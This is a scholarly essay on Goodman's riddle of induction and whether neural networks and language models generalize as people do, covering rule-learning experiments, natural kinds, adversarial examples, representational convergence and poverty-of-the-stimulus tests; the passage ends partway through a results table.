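### Learning rules from labelled shapes

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) used a task with 112 rules. A learner sees a few objects that vary in size, colour and shape, decides which are "wudsy", and then sees the right answers before the next set. The learner labels about 75 objects over 25 sets. About 22 people had attempted each rule in an earlier study, and the models got the same objects described in words.

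Thirty-four of the rules combine features of a single object, such as "blue or small". The other 78 also compare the object with the rest of the set, such as "the only blue object". The table gives accuracy on the last quarter of the objects.

| Learner | Rules about one object | Rules that compare objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 79% |
| Gemma-7B (Google, 2024) | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 99% | 74% |
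| Llama 2 70B (Meta, 2023) | 92% | 74% |

On rules about one object, the best models equalled or beat the average person. Their scores were nearly as close to people's on rules that compare objects, but those scores are weaker evidence that the models generalize as people do. After 14 sets, GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, scored 71% on those rules and people scored 75%, so a learner can apparently get near the human score without learning much about the rule.

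Accuracy also doesn't show the order in which learners discover things. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, taught 207 people to sort pictures of eight bugs into good and bad. Sorting by one feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. The researchers also trained 207 small networks, each on the sequence of bugs that one of the people saw. These networks had 32 hidden units and had never processed any text.

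People and models both tended to learn the simple rule first and apply it to the exceptions as well. When the bugs came in mixed order, people got only 44% of the exceptions right in the first block, which is worse than guessing. Training order also affected people and models similarly. The table shows the share that, at the end, followed both the rule and its exceptions.

| Order of training | People | Networks |
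|---|---|---|
| No exceptions at first, then more and more | 65% | 51% |
| Mixed throughout | 44% | 41% |
| Many exceptions at first, then fewer and fewer | 19% | 29% |

Rubruck and colleagues set the networks' learning rate, noise and rate of random errors to match people's average accuracy, which explains some of the resemblance. But they used the same settings for all three training orders, and the mix of strategies among the networks resembled that of people trained in the same order more than chance would predict. This is good evidence that learning proceeds similarly in the networks and in people, at least for a task with eight stimuli.

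### Which features matter

People also expect some features to matter more than others. In the study by Tamkin and colleagues, participants saw two labelled sentences and an instruction with the deciding feature blanked out. Some sentences varied both in whether they named someone and in whether they contained a negation, as in "Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio". Either feature could have explained the labels. When negation was the intended feature, people were right every time, while the 2022 models were not. Nothing in the prompt pointed to negation, so people presumably found it more noticeable to begin with.

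Children have a similar expectation about names and tend to apply a new noun to objects of the same shape rather than the same colour or texture. According to *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), image networks trained on a standard collection of photographs have favoured texture instead, though later work found that this varies with their design and training.

Goodman called such an expectation an overhypothesis, a generalization about what kind of generalization to expect. A child who knows that balls are round and blocks are square may conclude that names usually go with shapes. The child then needs only one example of a "zull" to learn what shape zulls are. In a 2002 experiment, 17-month-olds who learned names for several groups of same-shaped objects began to sort completely new objects by shape.

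Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, tested whether predicting text is enough to produce overhypotheses. He trained small transformers, with 3.4 to 25.6 million weights, on artificial sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". "Mundi" is a shape that all blickets share, while the words for colour and texture vary. In 120 training runs, the models always preferred the right shape to a wrong one for nouns they had seen in training. For new nouns, they were right 50% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cacioli concludes that this kind of training did not produce overhypotheses.

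The main test can't support that conclusion, because it used new nouns without giving an example of any of them. The shape of a zull can't be worked out from the rule that names go with shapes, so a child who fully understood this overhypothesis would also have scored 50%.

A follow-up test did give one example. The correct shape out of ten rose from an average rank of 5.65 to 4.28 in the model's predictions. But it rose almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun, so the model had not connected the shape with the noun in the example. This test is fairer, but unlike a child, who can hear the difference between new nouns, the models could barely distinguish them. The nouns had never appeared in training, and the networks' internal representations of them were almost identical. A better experiment would include the new nouns in training sentences that leave out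 their shape, and then give one example of each. Until someone does that, it remains open whether ordinary pretraining produces overhypotheses.

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem with an experiment on property induction. They invented eight creatures with made-up names and arranged them in a family tree, so that close relatives shared more properties. They then mixed sentences about the creatures' properties into the ordinary training text of several open models, without ever describing the tree. One creature also had an extra property that no sentence attributed to its closest relative.

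The models still gave the close relative a higher probability of having that property than of having comparable properties of more distant creatures. This difference disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training text. The study had no human participants, but people show the same pattern with robins, sparrows and whales. Predicting text can therefore teach a model which things to generalize between, provided the training text mentions them.

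### What scale and prompting change

An earlier paper by Han's group, *Human-like property induction is a challenge for large language models*, proposed that making GPT-3 larger was unlikely to make its reasoning more human-like. GPT-4's results about a year later went against that prediction, although OpenAI had changed more than the model's size.

In a second experiment, Han and colleagues asked 610 people to rate single arguments from 0 to 100. GPT-4's ratings were close to people's when the conclusion was about one kind of animal or vehicle. But when a single fact supported a conclusion about all mammals, GPT-4's ratings did not correlate with people's, and GPT-3 did better. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback had made GPT-4 less likely to accept conclusions that go far beyond the stated facts.

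A model's size alone is a poor guide to how closely it generalizes as people do. In the experiment with invented creatures, which used models of 70 million to 7 billion weights, larger models generalized less along the family tree than smaller ones given the same sentences. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can memorize each fact separately and so has less need to group the creatures. They confirmed that the larger models memorized faster. In the task with labelled shapes, Gemma-7B did better overall than Llama 2 70B, which has about ten times as many weights.

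Prompting can greatly change how a single model generalizes, as it did with GPT-4o in the number game. It can also override what a model learned in training. Sobotka and colleagues trained two models on one grouping of the invented creatures, then gave them prompts that implied another. After enough repetitions of the new facts, both models generalized according to the new grouping. Any comparison between a model and people therefore depends on the prompt, and researchers who choose the prompt that gives the most human-like answers are measuring what the model can do more than what it usually does.

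### Agreement in answers and agreement in process

To test whether the models reached their answers by the same methods as people, Han and colleagues asked them to rate how similar pairs of animals or vehicles were. GPT-3's ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.4, and GPT-4's at more than 0.6. The researchers then put these ratings into a standard psychological formula for judging arguments. For conclusions about a single kind of thing, the formula's results matched people's judgments better than GPT-3's own judgments did on four of six sets of arguments. This suggests that GPT-3 had usable information about which things are alike, but often didn't apply it as people do. The formula improved much less on GPT-4's own judgments.

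Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state the rule it was using to label shapes. Its labels agreed with its stated rules about 96% of the time, so the statements seem to be a fair guide to its behaviour. Its final statement fitted every example in 44% of cases for rules about one object, but in none for rules that compare objects. When the true rule was "the only blue object", GPT-4 gave "small blue rectangle or triangle", which got 82% of the labels right. It was listing features of past examples instead of stating the comparison. People might do the same, but nobody has good records of the rules they had in mind.

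Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-7B on people's answers, including the wrong ones, and tested it on new sequences of objects. The model accounted for 85% of the variation in people's answers, more than the best existing Bayesian model. A copy fine-tuned on the correct answers was right more often but accounted for only 58%. The model trained on people's answers often went wrong at the same points in a sequence as people did, so Loo and colleagues infer that it may have been considering similar rules in a similar order.

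That inference is plausible, but the training rewarded the model for matching people's answers, and a model could learn to predict human mistakes without making them for human reasons. The fit held up on 20 rules that Loo and colleagues had left out of the training, which counts against simple memorization, but those rules used the same logical parts as the training rules. On two rules of a new kind, about which colour was in the majority or minority, the fine-tuned model behaved almost exactly as it had before fine-tuning.

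## Whether the categories networks learn are natural kinds

When a language model extends a fact about robins to sparrows, as people do, it may do so because the two birds really are alike in ways that matter for prediction. Several philosophers have answered Goodman in a similar way, holding that "green" is projectible and "grue" is not because of what the world is like, and not only because of our habits or language. They call the groupings that support induction natural kinds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), a grouping is a natural kind if it follows divisions that exist in nature, and not divisions that people have made for their own purposes.

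If natural kinds exist, we might expect a learner that predicts well to find them, whatever its design. Researchers can test this with neural networks.

### Four accounts of natural categories

In a 1969 paper, W. V. Quine started from similarity, observing that two green emeralds are more alike than two grue emeralds of which only one is green. People are born with a sense of which things are alike, and Quine thought natural selection had shaped it. Creatures whose inductions are always wrong, he wrote, "have a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes how science gradually replaces this inborn sense with standards of similarity based on theory. For example, dolphins look like fish, but biologists class them as mammals.

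On Richard Boyd's account, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Robins have similar beaks, songs and nesting habits because they share ancestors and breed with one another. Someone who knows that a bird has a few of these properties can therefore expect it to have the rest.

David Lewis held that every collection of things, including the grue things, has a corresponding property, but that only a small minority of properties are natural. He insisted that human psychology has nothing to do with which ones are natural, and Scholz (2024), in *Conceptual Spaces*, quotes him rejecting the idea that some properties are more natural because our minds single them out.

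The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors took the opposite approach and looked for naturalness in how minds represent things. He describes a concept as a region in a space. The dimensions of the space are qualities such as hue, brightness and size, and nearby points represent similar things. He proposes that natural properties are convex regions, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region lies entirely within it.

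Grue fails this test in a space of colour and time. A green stone first examined ten years before t and a blue stone first examined a year after t are both grue. A stone four-fifths of the way from the first to the second is mostly blue and is examined just over a year before t, so it is bleen, not grue. Green passes, because a stone whose colour lies between two shades of green is green whenever anyone examines it.

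Of the four, only Gärdenfors had artificial learners in mind, so the last column of this table is partly extrapolation.

| Account | What makes a category natural | What a successful learner should acquire |
|---|---|---|
| Quine | It fits a sense of similarity that evolution shaped and science refined | Whatever sense of similarity has worked in its own history |
| Boyd | A mechanism keeps its members' properties together | The same clusters as other learners, if it has to predict many properties |
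| Lewis | The world does, whatever anyone thinks | Natural properties, but only if success depends on them |
| Gärdenfors | It is convex in the learner's similarity space | Convex categories in its own space, which may not be ours |

Boyd's account suggests that successful learners will learn the same categories, and so does Lewis's with the added assumption. Quine's and Gärdenfors's accounts allow two learners to succeed with different categories.

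Gärdenfors saw that this freedom is a problem, because anyone could choose a space in which their favourite properties count as natural. If the colour axis runs from grue to bleen, grue is convex and green is not. He replied that our spaces are not arbitrary, because evolution and experience have adapted them to the world. Scholz finds this insufficient, because evolution also favours some bad reasoning. A hiker who mistakes a boulder for a bear loses little, so people may have evolved to see agents where there are none, and the concept of a ghost is presumably convex even though it refers to nothing real.

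Scholz concludes that our best concepts work because they capture real structure, and that this best explains how people can vaccinate against polio or send rockets to Mars. That inference seems reasonable, though it relies on the record of science so far.

### How much natural categories help

Thorn and Schurz doubt that induction needs natural categories. In one simulation they picked sets of objects at random from a population of 10,000, so the members of a set had nothing in common except belonging to it. They then drew random samples of 100 objects. On average, the share of the sample that belonged to a set was within about four percentage points of that set's share of the population. An arbitrary category can therefore be projectible, provided that its membership doesn't depend on which objects are sampled.

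In another simulation, Thorn and Schurz found that natural categories did have an advantage when samples were small. They created populations of a million objects with four measurable qualities, clustered around eight prototypes. One set of categories divided the range of one quality into eight equal intervals. The other grouped the sampled objects into eight clusters by overall similarity. With small samples, the clusters gave better estimates of how common each category was in the population, but the advantage faded as samples grew.

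The advantage was small, but Thorn and Schurz argue that it would matter to animals that must act on a few observations. This supports Quine's evolutionary story to some extent. But the simulation measured only how well a learner can estimate the size of a category. It did not test the more important use of Boyd's clusters, which is to let a learner infer one property from another.

### Features that people cannot use

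The best evidence that a learner can succeed with categories unlike ours comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network give a wrong answer. In a well-known case, researchers changed the pixels of a panda photograph by amounts too small for people to notice. A network that had recognized the panda then labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

Researchers first assumed that such errors came from quirks a network picked up from its training images. But the same altered images often fooled other networks, including ones with different designs and training sets, and often produced the same wrong label. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered an explanation, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner discusses in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*.

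Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a network would misclassify them, gave each image the wrong label the network had chosen, and trained a new network on only these images. To a person, the training set looked full of mistakes, such as pictures of dogs labelled "cat". Yet the new network did well on unaltered photographs. The alterations must therefore have contained features that also occur in real pictures of cats. In a second experiment, the researchers removed such features from the training images. The resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on unaltered photographs.

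Several groups wrote commentaries on these experiments, and according to Buckner, even those who were sceptical at first replicated and extended the results. Ilyas and colleagues called the features "non-robust" because small changes to an image can reverse them. People apparently can't recognize these features, perhaps because they consist of fine detail spread over the whole image. But people can sometimes make sense of what misleads a network. When Zhou and Firestone showed people nonsense images that networks had confidently labelled, they guessed the networks' labels more often than chance.

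Buckner's lesson for Goodman's riddle is that a predicate might be projectible without being natural to us. The features predict the labels of new images, so by the usual test they are projectible, but they are not natural in Quine's sense because people do not perceive the similarity they pick out. Quine's evolutionary argument gives us some reason to trust the categories we were born with, but no reason to think other categories would fail.

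Many birds, for example, have a type of colour receptor that humans lack, so plumage that looks dull to us may have strong contrasts for them. Those contrasts help explain how the birds choose mates, even though humans can't see them.

Gärdenfors's criterion doesn't help us decide whether a network's features are natural, because a standard image network satisfies it automatically. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, z. It then gives every category i a score,

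sᵢ = wᵢ · z + bᵢ,

and chooses the category with the highest score. Suppose "gibbon" outscores "panda" at two points, A and B. The difference between the two scores is itself a weighted sum plus a constant, so anywhere on the line from A to B its value lies between its values at the ends. "Gibbon" therefore wins all along the line. The same is true against every other category, so the gibbon region is convex, and it includes the altered panda. A network with the same kind of final layer, trained to sort stones into grue and bleen, would have convex regions for those too. Gärdenfors meant convexity to be necessary for naturalness, not sufficient, so this does not refute him. But it does mean that the choice of space has to do nearly all the work.

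### Real features or artifacts

A feature can help a network make predictions without belonging to anything in the picture. Buckner points out that people had debated whether the networks were picking up signal or noise, and had overlooked artifacts. An artifact is a product of the method of observation that can still be useful for prediction. For example, a lens flare in a photograph is a good guide to where the light came from, but nothing in the scene has the flare's shape.

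His mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. If we approximate a signal that jumps from one value to another by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots near the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number of waves removes it. We can use the overshoot to locate the jump, but we would get the signal's height there wrong if we read it from the sum. Something similar could happen inside a network, whose layers also build complicated functions out of simple ones.

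Buckner suggests several ways to tell the two apart. Researchers could classify the features and find out which design choices produce them, as they did with the checkerboard patterns that early image generators left in their pictures. They could also apply many methods to the same data, since a feature that appears with all of them is less likely to be an artifact of any one. This works only if the methods differ in the right respects, and researchers can't be sure which respects those are until they know what produces the feature.

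Adversarial images that fool many networks already provide some evidence of this kind, but it is weaker than it seems, because varying the method cannot reveal an artifact of the data. If most of the cat photographs in a collection came from similar cameras, networks of every design might learn to recognize traces of those cameras. The traces would predict the labels of new photographs from the same collection, even though they are not features of cats.

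Buckner's most convincing test of whether a feature is real is to change it and see whether the predicted effect follows. On one cycle route in Germany, light flickering through the trees used to give him a visual migraine, so the jagged pattern in his vision was a perfect predictor of that forest. Taking migraine medicine would not have changed the trees. But if chemists could alter a feature that a network uses to predict how a protein folds, and the protein then folded as the network predicted, the feature would very probably be real.

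This test suits Boyd's account, because a mechanism that holds properties together should respond to interference. A related test comes from the philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi, who says scientists revise their categories until the members share properties that enter into new generalizations. A texture that predicts only the label "cat" would fail this test, while one that also predicted an animal's diet or closest relatives would have a much better claim to mark out a kind. The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues tested only labels, so they show that the features are projectible for that purpose, but not whether they mark out kinds.

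### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Agreement between independent observers has long seemed a good sign that categories are real. Slater and Borghini's *Lessons from the Scientific Butchery* quotes a 1987 remark that the most convincing evidence that species are real was finding that people in the mountains of New Guinea recognize the same ones as Western scientists. Such agreement suggests that people discover species rather than invent them.

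In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a similar argument about networks. They reported that as networks get larger and more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even when one network has learned from images and another from text. According to their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, this happens because the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the one reality behind all their data. If the hypothesis is true, it would support accounts like Boyd's and Lewis's.

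To compare two networks, researchers give both the same set of inputs, or matching ones such as pictures and their captions. Each network turns an input into a list of numbers. The lists themselves are not comparable, because the networks use their numbers differently. But researchers can check whether inputs that are close together in one network are close together in the other. Two common measures are:

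- **Centred kernel alignment (CKA):** This compares the whole pattern of similarities. If X and Y contain the two networks' numbers, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted, then CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means the patterns match exactly, apart from scale.
- **Neighbour overlap:** This takes the k inputs closest to each input in one network and counts what share of them are also among the k closest in the other.

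### What survives calibration

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers measured it. Larger networks represent each input with a longer list of numbers. When the lists are long relative to the number of inputs, CKA is well above zero even for two unrelated sets of random numbers. In Huh and colleagues' comparisons, each list had up to eight times as many numbers as there were inputs. Neighbour overlap barely has this problem. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, the overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%, however long the lists are.

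Larger networks also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually report the score of the best-matching pair of layers. Two 30-layer networks have 900 possible pairs and two 60-layer networks have 3,600, so the best score rises with depth even if no layers match.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects at once:

1. Compute the best score, s, for the correctly matched pictures and captions.
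2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, and compute the best score again in exactly the same way.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times, and find the level τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

A raw score of 0.6 would become 0.2 if τ were 0.5. Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how closely each score tracked the language model's capability.

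| Measure | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (how well one space fits the other after rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of ten nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

More capable models' representations still converged on which inputs are close together, but the convergence in overall geometry, including how close those inputs are, largely disappeared. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

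The correction weakens the original claim less than the table might suggest, because Huh and colleagues had themselves reported only "a very weak trend of alignment" with CKA. Their main evidence was neighbour overlap, which still holds after the correction. That overlap is a reason to think that models find the same narrow groupings, such as small songbirds, but it is weaker evidence that they find the same broad categories, such as animals, whose members may be far apart.

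Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of why neighbourhoods would match when distances do not. They propose that every object has a short list of attributes shared by all models, and that each model gives those attributes its own weights. Two objects are then similar to the extent that they share heavily weighted attributes.

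For example, suppose a robin and a sparrow share the attributes "animal", "feathered" and "flies", while a robin and a whale share only "animal". A model that counts each shared attribute as 1 gives the pairs similarities of 3 and 1. A model that counts "animal" as 4 and the others as 1 gives them 6 and 4. In both models the sparrow is closer to the robin than the whale is, but the ratio of the similarities is 3:1 in the first and 3:2 in the second.

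To test the idea, Bangachev and colleagues trained a second set of networks to break each model's numbers down into a few active features at a time. These features usually matched across models better than the original numbers did. Agreement between language models and text-embedding models (which turn text into a list of numbers) was higher for common words, as one would expect if models estimate the attributes of rare words less accurately. This is the most promising defence of the Platonic hypothesis so far, because it specifies what the models might be converging on. But it assumes that one list of attributes is correct for every model, which is close to assuming that natural properties exist.

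### Untrained models can be more alike

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, then repeated the comparison with random weights. The models were more alike with random weights than after training, the opposite of what we would expect if training brought models closer to reality.

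| Measure | Trained models | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.612 | 0.864 |
| Overlap of five nearest neighbours | 0.435 | 0.592 |

Usama and Chang conclude that models start out alike because their designs are alike, and that training makes them less alike. They also found that models were more alike on problems most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems most of them got right (0.830), so a high similarity score can reflect a shared failure. Mathematics showed the opposite pattern.

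The CKA figures are uncalibrated, and with only 800 problems and thousands of numbers per model, chance could account for part of them. The score also seems to depend heavily on which layers go into the average, since the same trained models score well above 0.8 in other parts of the study. The neighbour figures are harder to attribute to chance, which would give an overlap of only 5/799, or 0.6%. The models probably share neighbours because they all received the same text. Random weights preserve some of the similarity in their input, so two problems with similar wording can stay close together in every untrained model.

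If that explanation is right, a high level of agreement between language models shows very little about what they have learned. But the explanation doesn't account for why agreement rises with capability, or why it appears between a model given pictures and one given captions. Those are the results that remained after calibration, and the Platonic hypothesis now depends mainly on them.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that the shared structure is real but reject the Platonic reading. In one study they describe, images were matched to words without labelled pairs, using only the similarities within each set. With ten categories, 51% of the matches were correct, compared with 10% for guessing. But the structure might come from the algorithms that produce the representations, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on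 Earth. Kinds local to Earth would still be good enough for most induction, since species are local to Earth too. The first two possibilities are more damaging because the agreement would then not be about the world outside the learners.

### What a shared representation is about

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object to inferring a shared representation of reality from similar organization. They draw on what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs in someone's brain whenever she meets a dog, but a horse on a dark evening can cause it too. If the pattern represents whatever causes it, then it represents dogs or horses in the dark, and she isn't mistaken when she takes the horse for a dog. Any theory of what a mental state is about has to allow for error, which a theory based only on causes or correlations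 fails to do.

Alignment scores are correlations of this sort. Two networks that both treated horses in the dark as dogs could have a perfect score, and the score would not show whether their shared category was "dog" or "dog or horse in the dark". Likewise, if researchers tested only stones examined before t, a network that grouped them by green and one that grouped them by grue could have identical patterns of similarity.

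Landau and Keren suggest the calibration results show that the disjunction problem has practical consequences, because larger models provide more opportunities for accidental alignment. They seem to conflate two problems. Shuffling the captions deals with accidental alignment, but Fodor's disjunction problem would remain even if the alignment were perfect and none of it accidental.

A defender can reply with a weaker version of the hypothesis, which Landau and Keren acknowledge. In this version, networks converge on a statistical model of whatever produces their data. An argument about natural kinds requires little more than this, because we can test whether a network's groupings support reliable predictions about new things without first deciding what its internal states represent.

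A more ambitious defender could borrow a theory of content from philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske. On their view, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. If evolution preserved the brain pattern because it helped our ancestors respond to dogs, then its response to the horse is an error. In Donald Davidson's Swampman story, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a living person. The copy has no history, so on this theory its thoughts are not about anything. Networks did not evolve, but Nicholas Shea argues that learning can also supply the necessary history, once success and failure begin to shape what a system does. Training gives a network this kind of history.

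This answers the worry about evolution, but it leaves open what training selected the network's internal states to detect. An image classifier's training rewarded it for matching labels, and fine textures may have helped as much as ears and whiskers. When the network labels an altered picture of a dog "cat", the internal state may have detected the texture that training selected it to detect. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether the state's function was to indicate the texture or the cat, which is the disjunction problem again.

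Landau and Keren recommend studying how the rest of the network uses a state because, on Shea's view, this use helps determine what the state represents. Usama and Chang did something similar. They trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's internal activity whether it would answer a problem correctly, and applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 63% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the part of the activity that best predicted correctness, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers changed, depending on the problems tested.

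The models may therefore share information they hardly use, but the classifier did only slightly better than guessing, so there was little shared information to remove. A better experiment would be to find a feature for "bird" that two models share, remove it from both, and see whether they stop extending facts about robins to sparrows.

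## Whether agreement with people comes from shared structure or shared data

Goodman's solution to his riddle was that people project "green" because they have often projected it before. Language models learn from text that people wrote. If he was right, a model trained on enough human writing should project "green" too, even if nothing in nature makes it a better predicate than "grue". The model's agreement with people would then not be evidence that "green" is better.

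### Goodman's theory of entrenchment

In Goodman's terms, a hypothesis is supported if some examined cases fit it, violated if some examined case contradicts it, and exhausted if no cases are left to examine. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are both supported, unviolated and unexhausted, so the evidence so far supports both equally. Goodman favored the first because people have used "green" in a great many past predictions and "grue" in hardly any, which makes "green" much better entrenched. On his account, when two hypotheses conflict and their evidence is equally good, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other.

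The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the definitions that follow from this:

- **Projectible:** The hypothesis is supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden.
- **Unprojectible:** The hypothesis is unsupported, violated, exhausted or overridden.
- **Nonprojectible:** The hypothesis conflicts with another, both have good evidence, and neither is overridden.

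"All emeralds are grue" is unprojectible because the green hypothesis overrides it. Two new technical terms that have fitted every sample so far might produce two nonprojectible hypotheses, because neither term has a history of use.

Entrenchment depends on how often people have projected a predicate, not on how often they have written the word. "Grue" appears in a great deal of philosophy, but almost always as an example of a predicate nobody would project. Predicates that apply to the same things share a record of projection, so French predictions that use "vert" add to the entrenchment of "green". A new predicate can inherit entrenchment from an older one. For example, the name of a newly discovered metal has no record of its own, but people have long projected the names of other metals.

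Goodman thought that "green" is the right category because it is entrenched, not the other way around. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* points out that this theory leaves open the possibility that our practice is an arbitrary accident of history. A community that had always projected grue, and for whom t was still in the future, would have libraries that recorded the same emeralds as ours and differed only in their predictions. A language model trained on those libraries would presumably predict blue emeralds after t, for the same reason that our models predict green ones.

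### Three explanations of the agreement

When a model generalizes as people do, there are at least three possible reasons:

- **The world:** Some predicates really do keep working, and both people and models have learned which ones. Aaronson leans towards this view of grue. He compares the riddle to the physicist Eugene Wigner's question of why mathematics is so useful in the natural sciences.
- **Shared biases:** Brains and networks both find certain rules easier to learn, whatever the data.
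- **Copied habits:** People have habits of prediction, and the model has picked these up from their writing.

All three could be true at once, but they predict different results when experimenters change the training data.

| Change to the training data | If the world explains it | If shared biases explain it | If copied habits explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentences that show the habit | Preference survives | Preference survives | Preference weakens or disappears |
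| Replace a human pattern with an equally regular unnatural one | Model learns the new pattern as easily | Model learns the new pattern less well | Model learns the new pattern as easily |
| Keep the facts but give the writers other habits | Preference survives | Preference survives, perhaps weakened | Preference follows the new habits |
| Keep the writers' habits but change the facts | Preference follows the new facts | Preference survives, perhaps weakened | Preference survives |

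Some philosophers think that no language model can be correctly described as copying. *Modelling Language* (2024) discusses the objection that these models are merely "corpus models", and replies that the objection oversimplifies training. GPT-3's developers used weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero and so discourages it from simply storing its text. On this view, the model learns the rules that produced the text. The reply seems right, but those rules include the writers' habits of prediction, so copying could still explain why models agree with people.

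Researchers have removed sentences and replaced patterns, mostly in experiments on grammar. Nobody seems to have varied the facts and the writers' habits separately.

### Word order without examples

English speakers say "two fluffy dogs" and not "fluffy two dogs". Across languages, adjectives tend to be closest to the noun, followed by numerals and then by words like "these". Of 576 languages in one survey, 472 follow this pattern. People also apply it to invented languages. In a 2014 experiment, participants learned phrases with a noun and a single modifier, so the examples didn't determine the order of two modifiers. When participants had to use two, they reliably chose the common order. Later experiments found the same preference in people whose native language conflicts with it.

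In *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) gave language models a similar problem. They took 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, found the 148,367 sentences in which a noun had more than one of these kinds of modifier, and rewrote each as sentences with one modifier per noun. They then trained models of three sizes from scratch, five of each size, and tested them on 150 pairs of phrases that differed only in the order of two modifiers.

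| Model size (weights) | Pairs on which it preferred the human-like order |
|---|---|
| 52 million | 76.0% |
| 110 million | 73.3% |
| 350 million | 70.0% |

All three scores are well above the 50% expected from guessing. The models cannot have copied the order from phrases with two modifiers, so the simplest copying explanation fails here.

The world explanation has a specific version for word order. Adjectives are more closely tied to particular nouns than numerals are, because fluffiness goes with dogs in a way that being two does not. A learner might put the most closely tied word nearest the noun. Linguists measure such ties by pointwise mutual information,

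PMI(m, n) = log [ p(m, n) / (p(m) p(n)) ],

which is high when a modifier m and a noun n occur together more often than chance would predict. In the training text, the average was 3.24 for adjectives, 2.59 for numerals and 0.82 for demonstratives (words like "these"), exactly the order that the theory needs. But when Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld used the measure to predict which order a model would prefer in each pair, it was right only 52% to 54% of the time. The models must have been using something else.

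The models may have been using indirect evidence. The filter did not count "the" as a modifier, so "the two dogs" and "the fluffy dogs" stayed in the corpus. A model that had learned that "these" behaves like "the" could infer where "these" belongs. This would help explain why the preference was strongest for a demonstrative with a numeral, where the two smaller models scored 94%. But it would also predict a strong preference for a demonstrative with an adjective, which was the models' weakest preference and is typically the strongest in people. The models therefore share the direction of the human preference but not its pattern, which is some evidence against a single bias common to both.

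Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld also looked for phrases such as "those two were very fast", which their filter would have missed, and found none. Their absence from nearly six million sentences of Wikipedia is surprising, and the parsing program may have overlooked some. They had already found that the program often misread "that one" at the start of a clause.

### Grammar from ten million words

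Linguists have their own version of the underdetermination problem, called the poverty of the stimulus. A child who hears "the man will leave" and "will the man leave?" could conclude that English forms questions by moving the first auxiliary verb (such as "will" or "did") to the front, or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules produce different questions from "the man who did read the book will leave". By age five or so, children consistently choose "will the man who did read the book leave?", which follows the main-clause rule, although sentences that could teach them this make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to them. Noam Chomsky and others concluded that children must be born with biases specific to language.

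Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested four such cases:

- **Questions:** which auxiliary moves to the front.
- **Islands:** phrases that a question cannot reach into, as in the ungrammatical "who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- **Binding:** which person "herself" or "himself" can refer to.
- **Wanna:** where "want to" can shorten to "wanna". "Who do you wanna laugh?" is wrong.

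The researchers trained small models on 10 to 50 million words, roughly what children hear by age five, mostly from transcribed speech. One version of the text had no direct examples of the correct rules. Another had the same number of sentences, with direct examples put back at their natural rate. The test had 4,500 pairs of sentences, and a model was right when it assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. They also tested a 5-gram model for comparison, a simple program that predicts each word from the four before it. The table gives accuracy after 10 million words, averaged over three training runs for the transformers.

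| Test | Transformer, no direct examples | Transformer, direct examples | 5-gram, no direct examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68% | 68% | 58% |
| Questions | 56% | 55% | 61% |
| Binding | 53% | 53% | 45% |
| Wanna | 78% | 65% | 77% |

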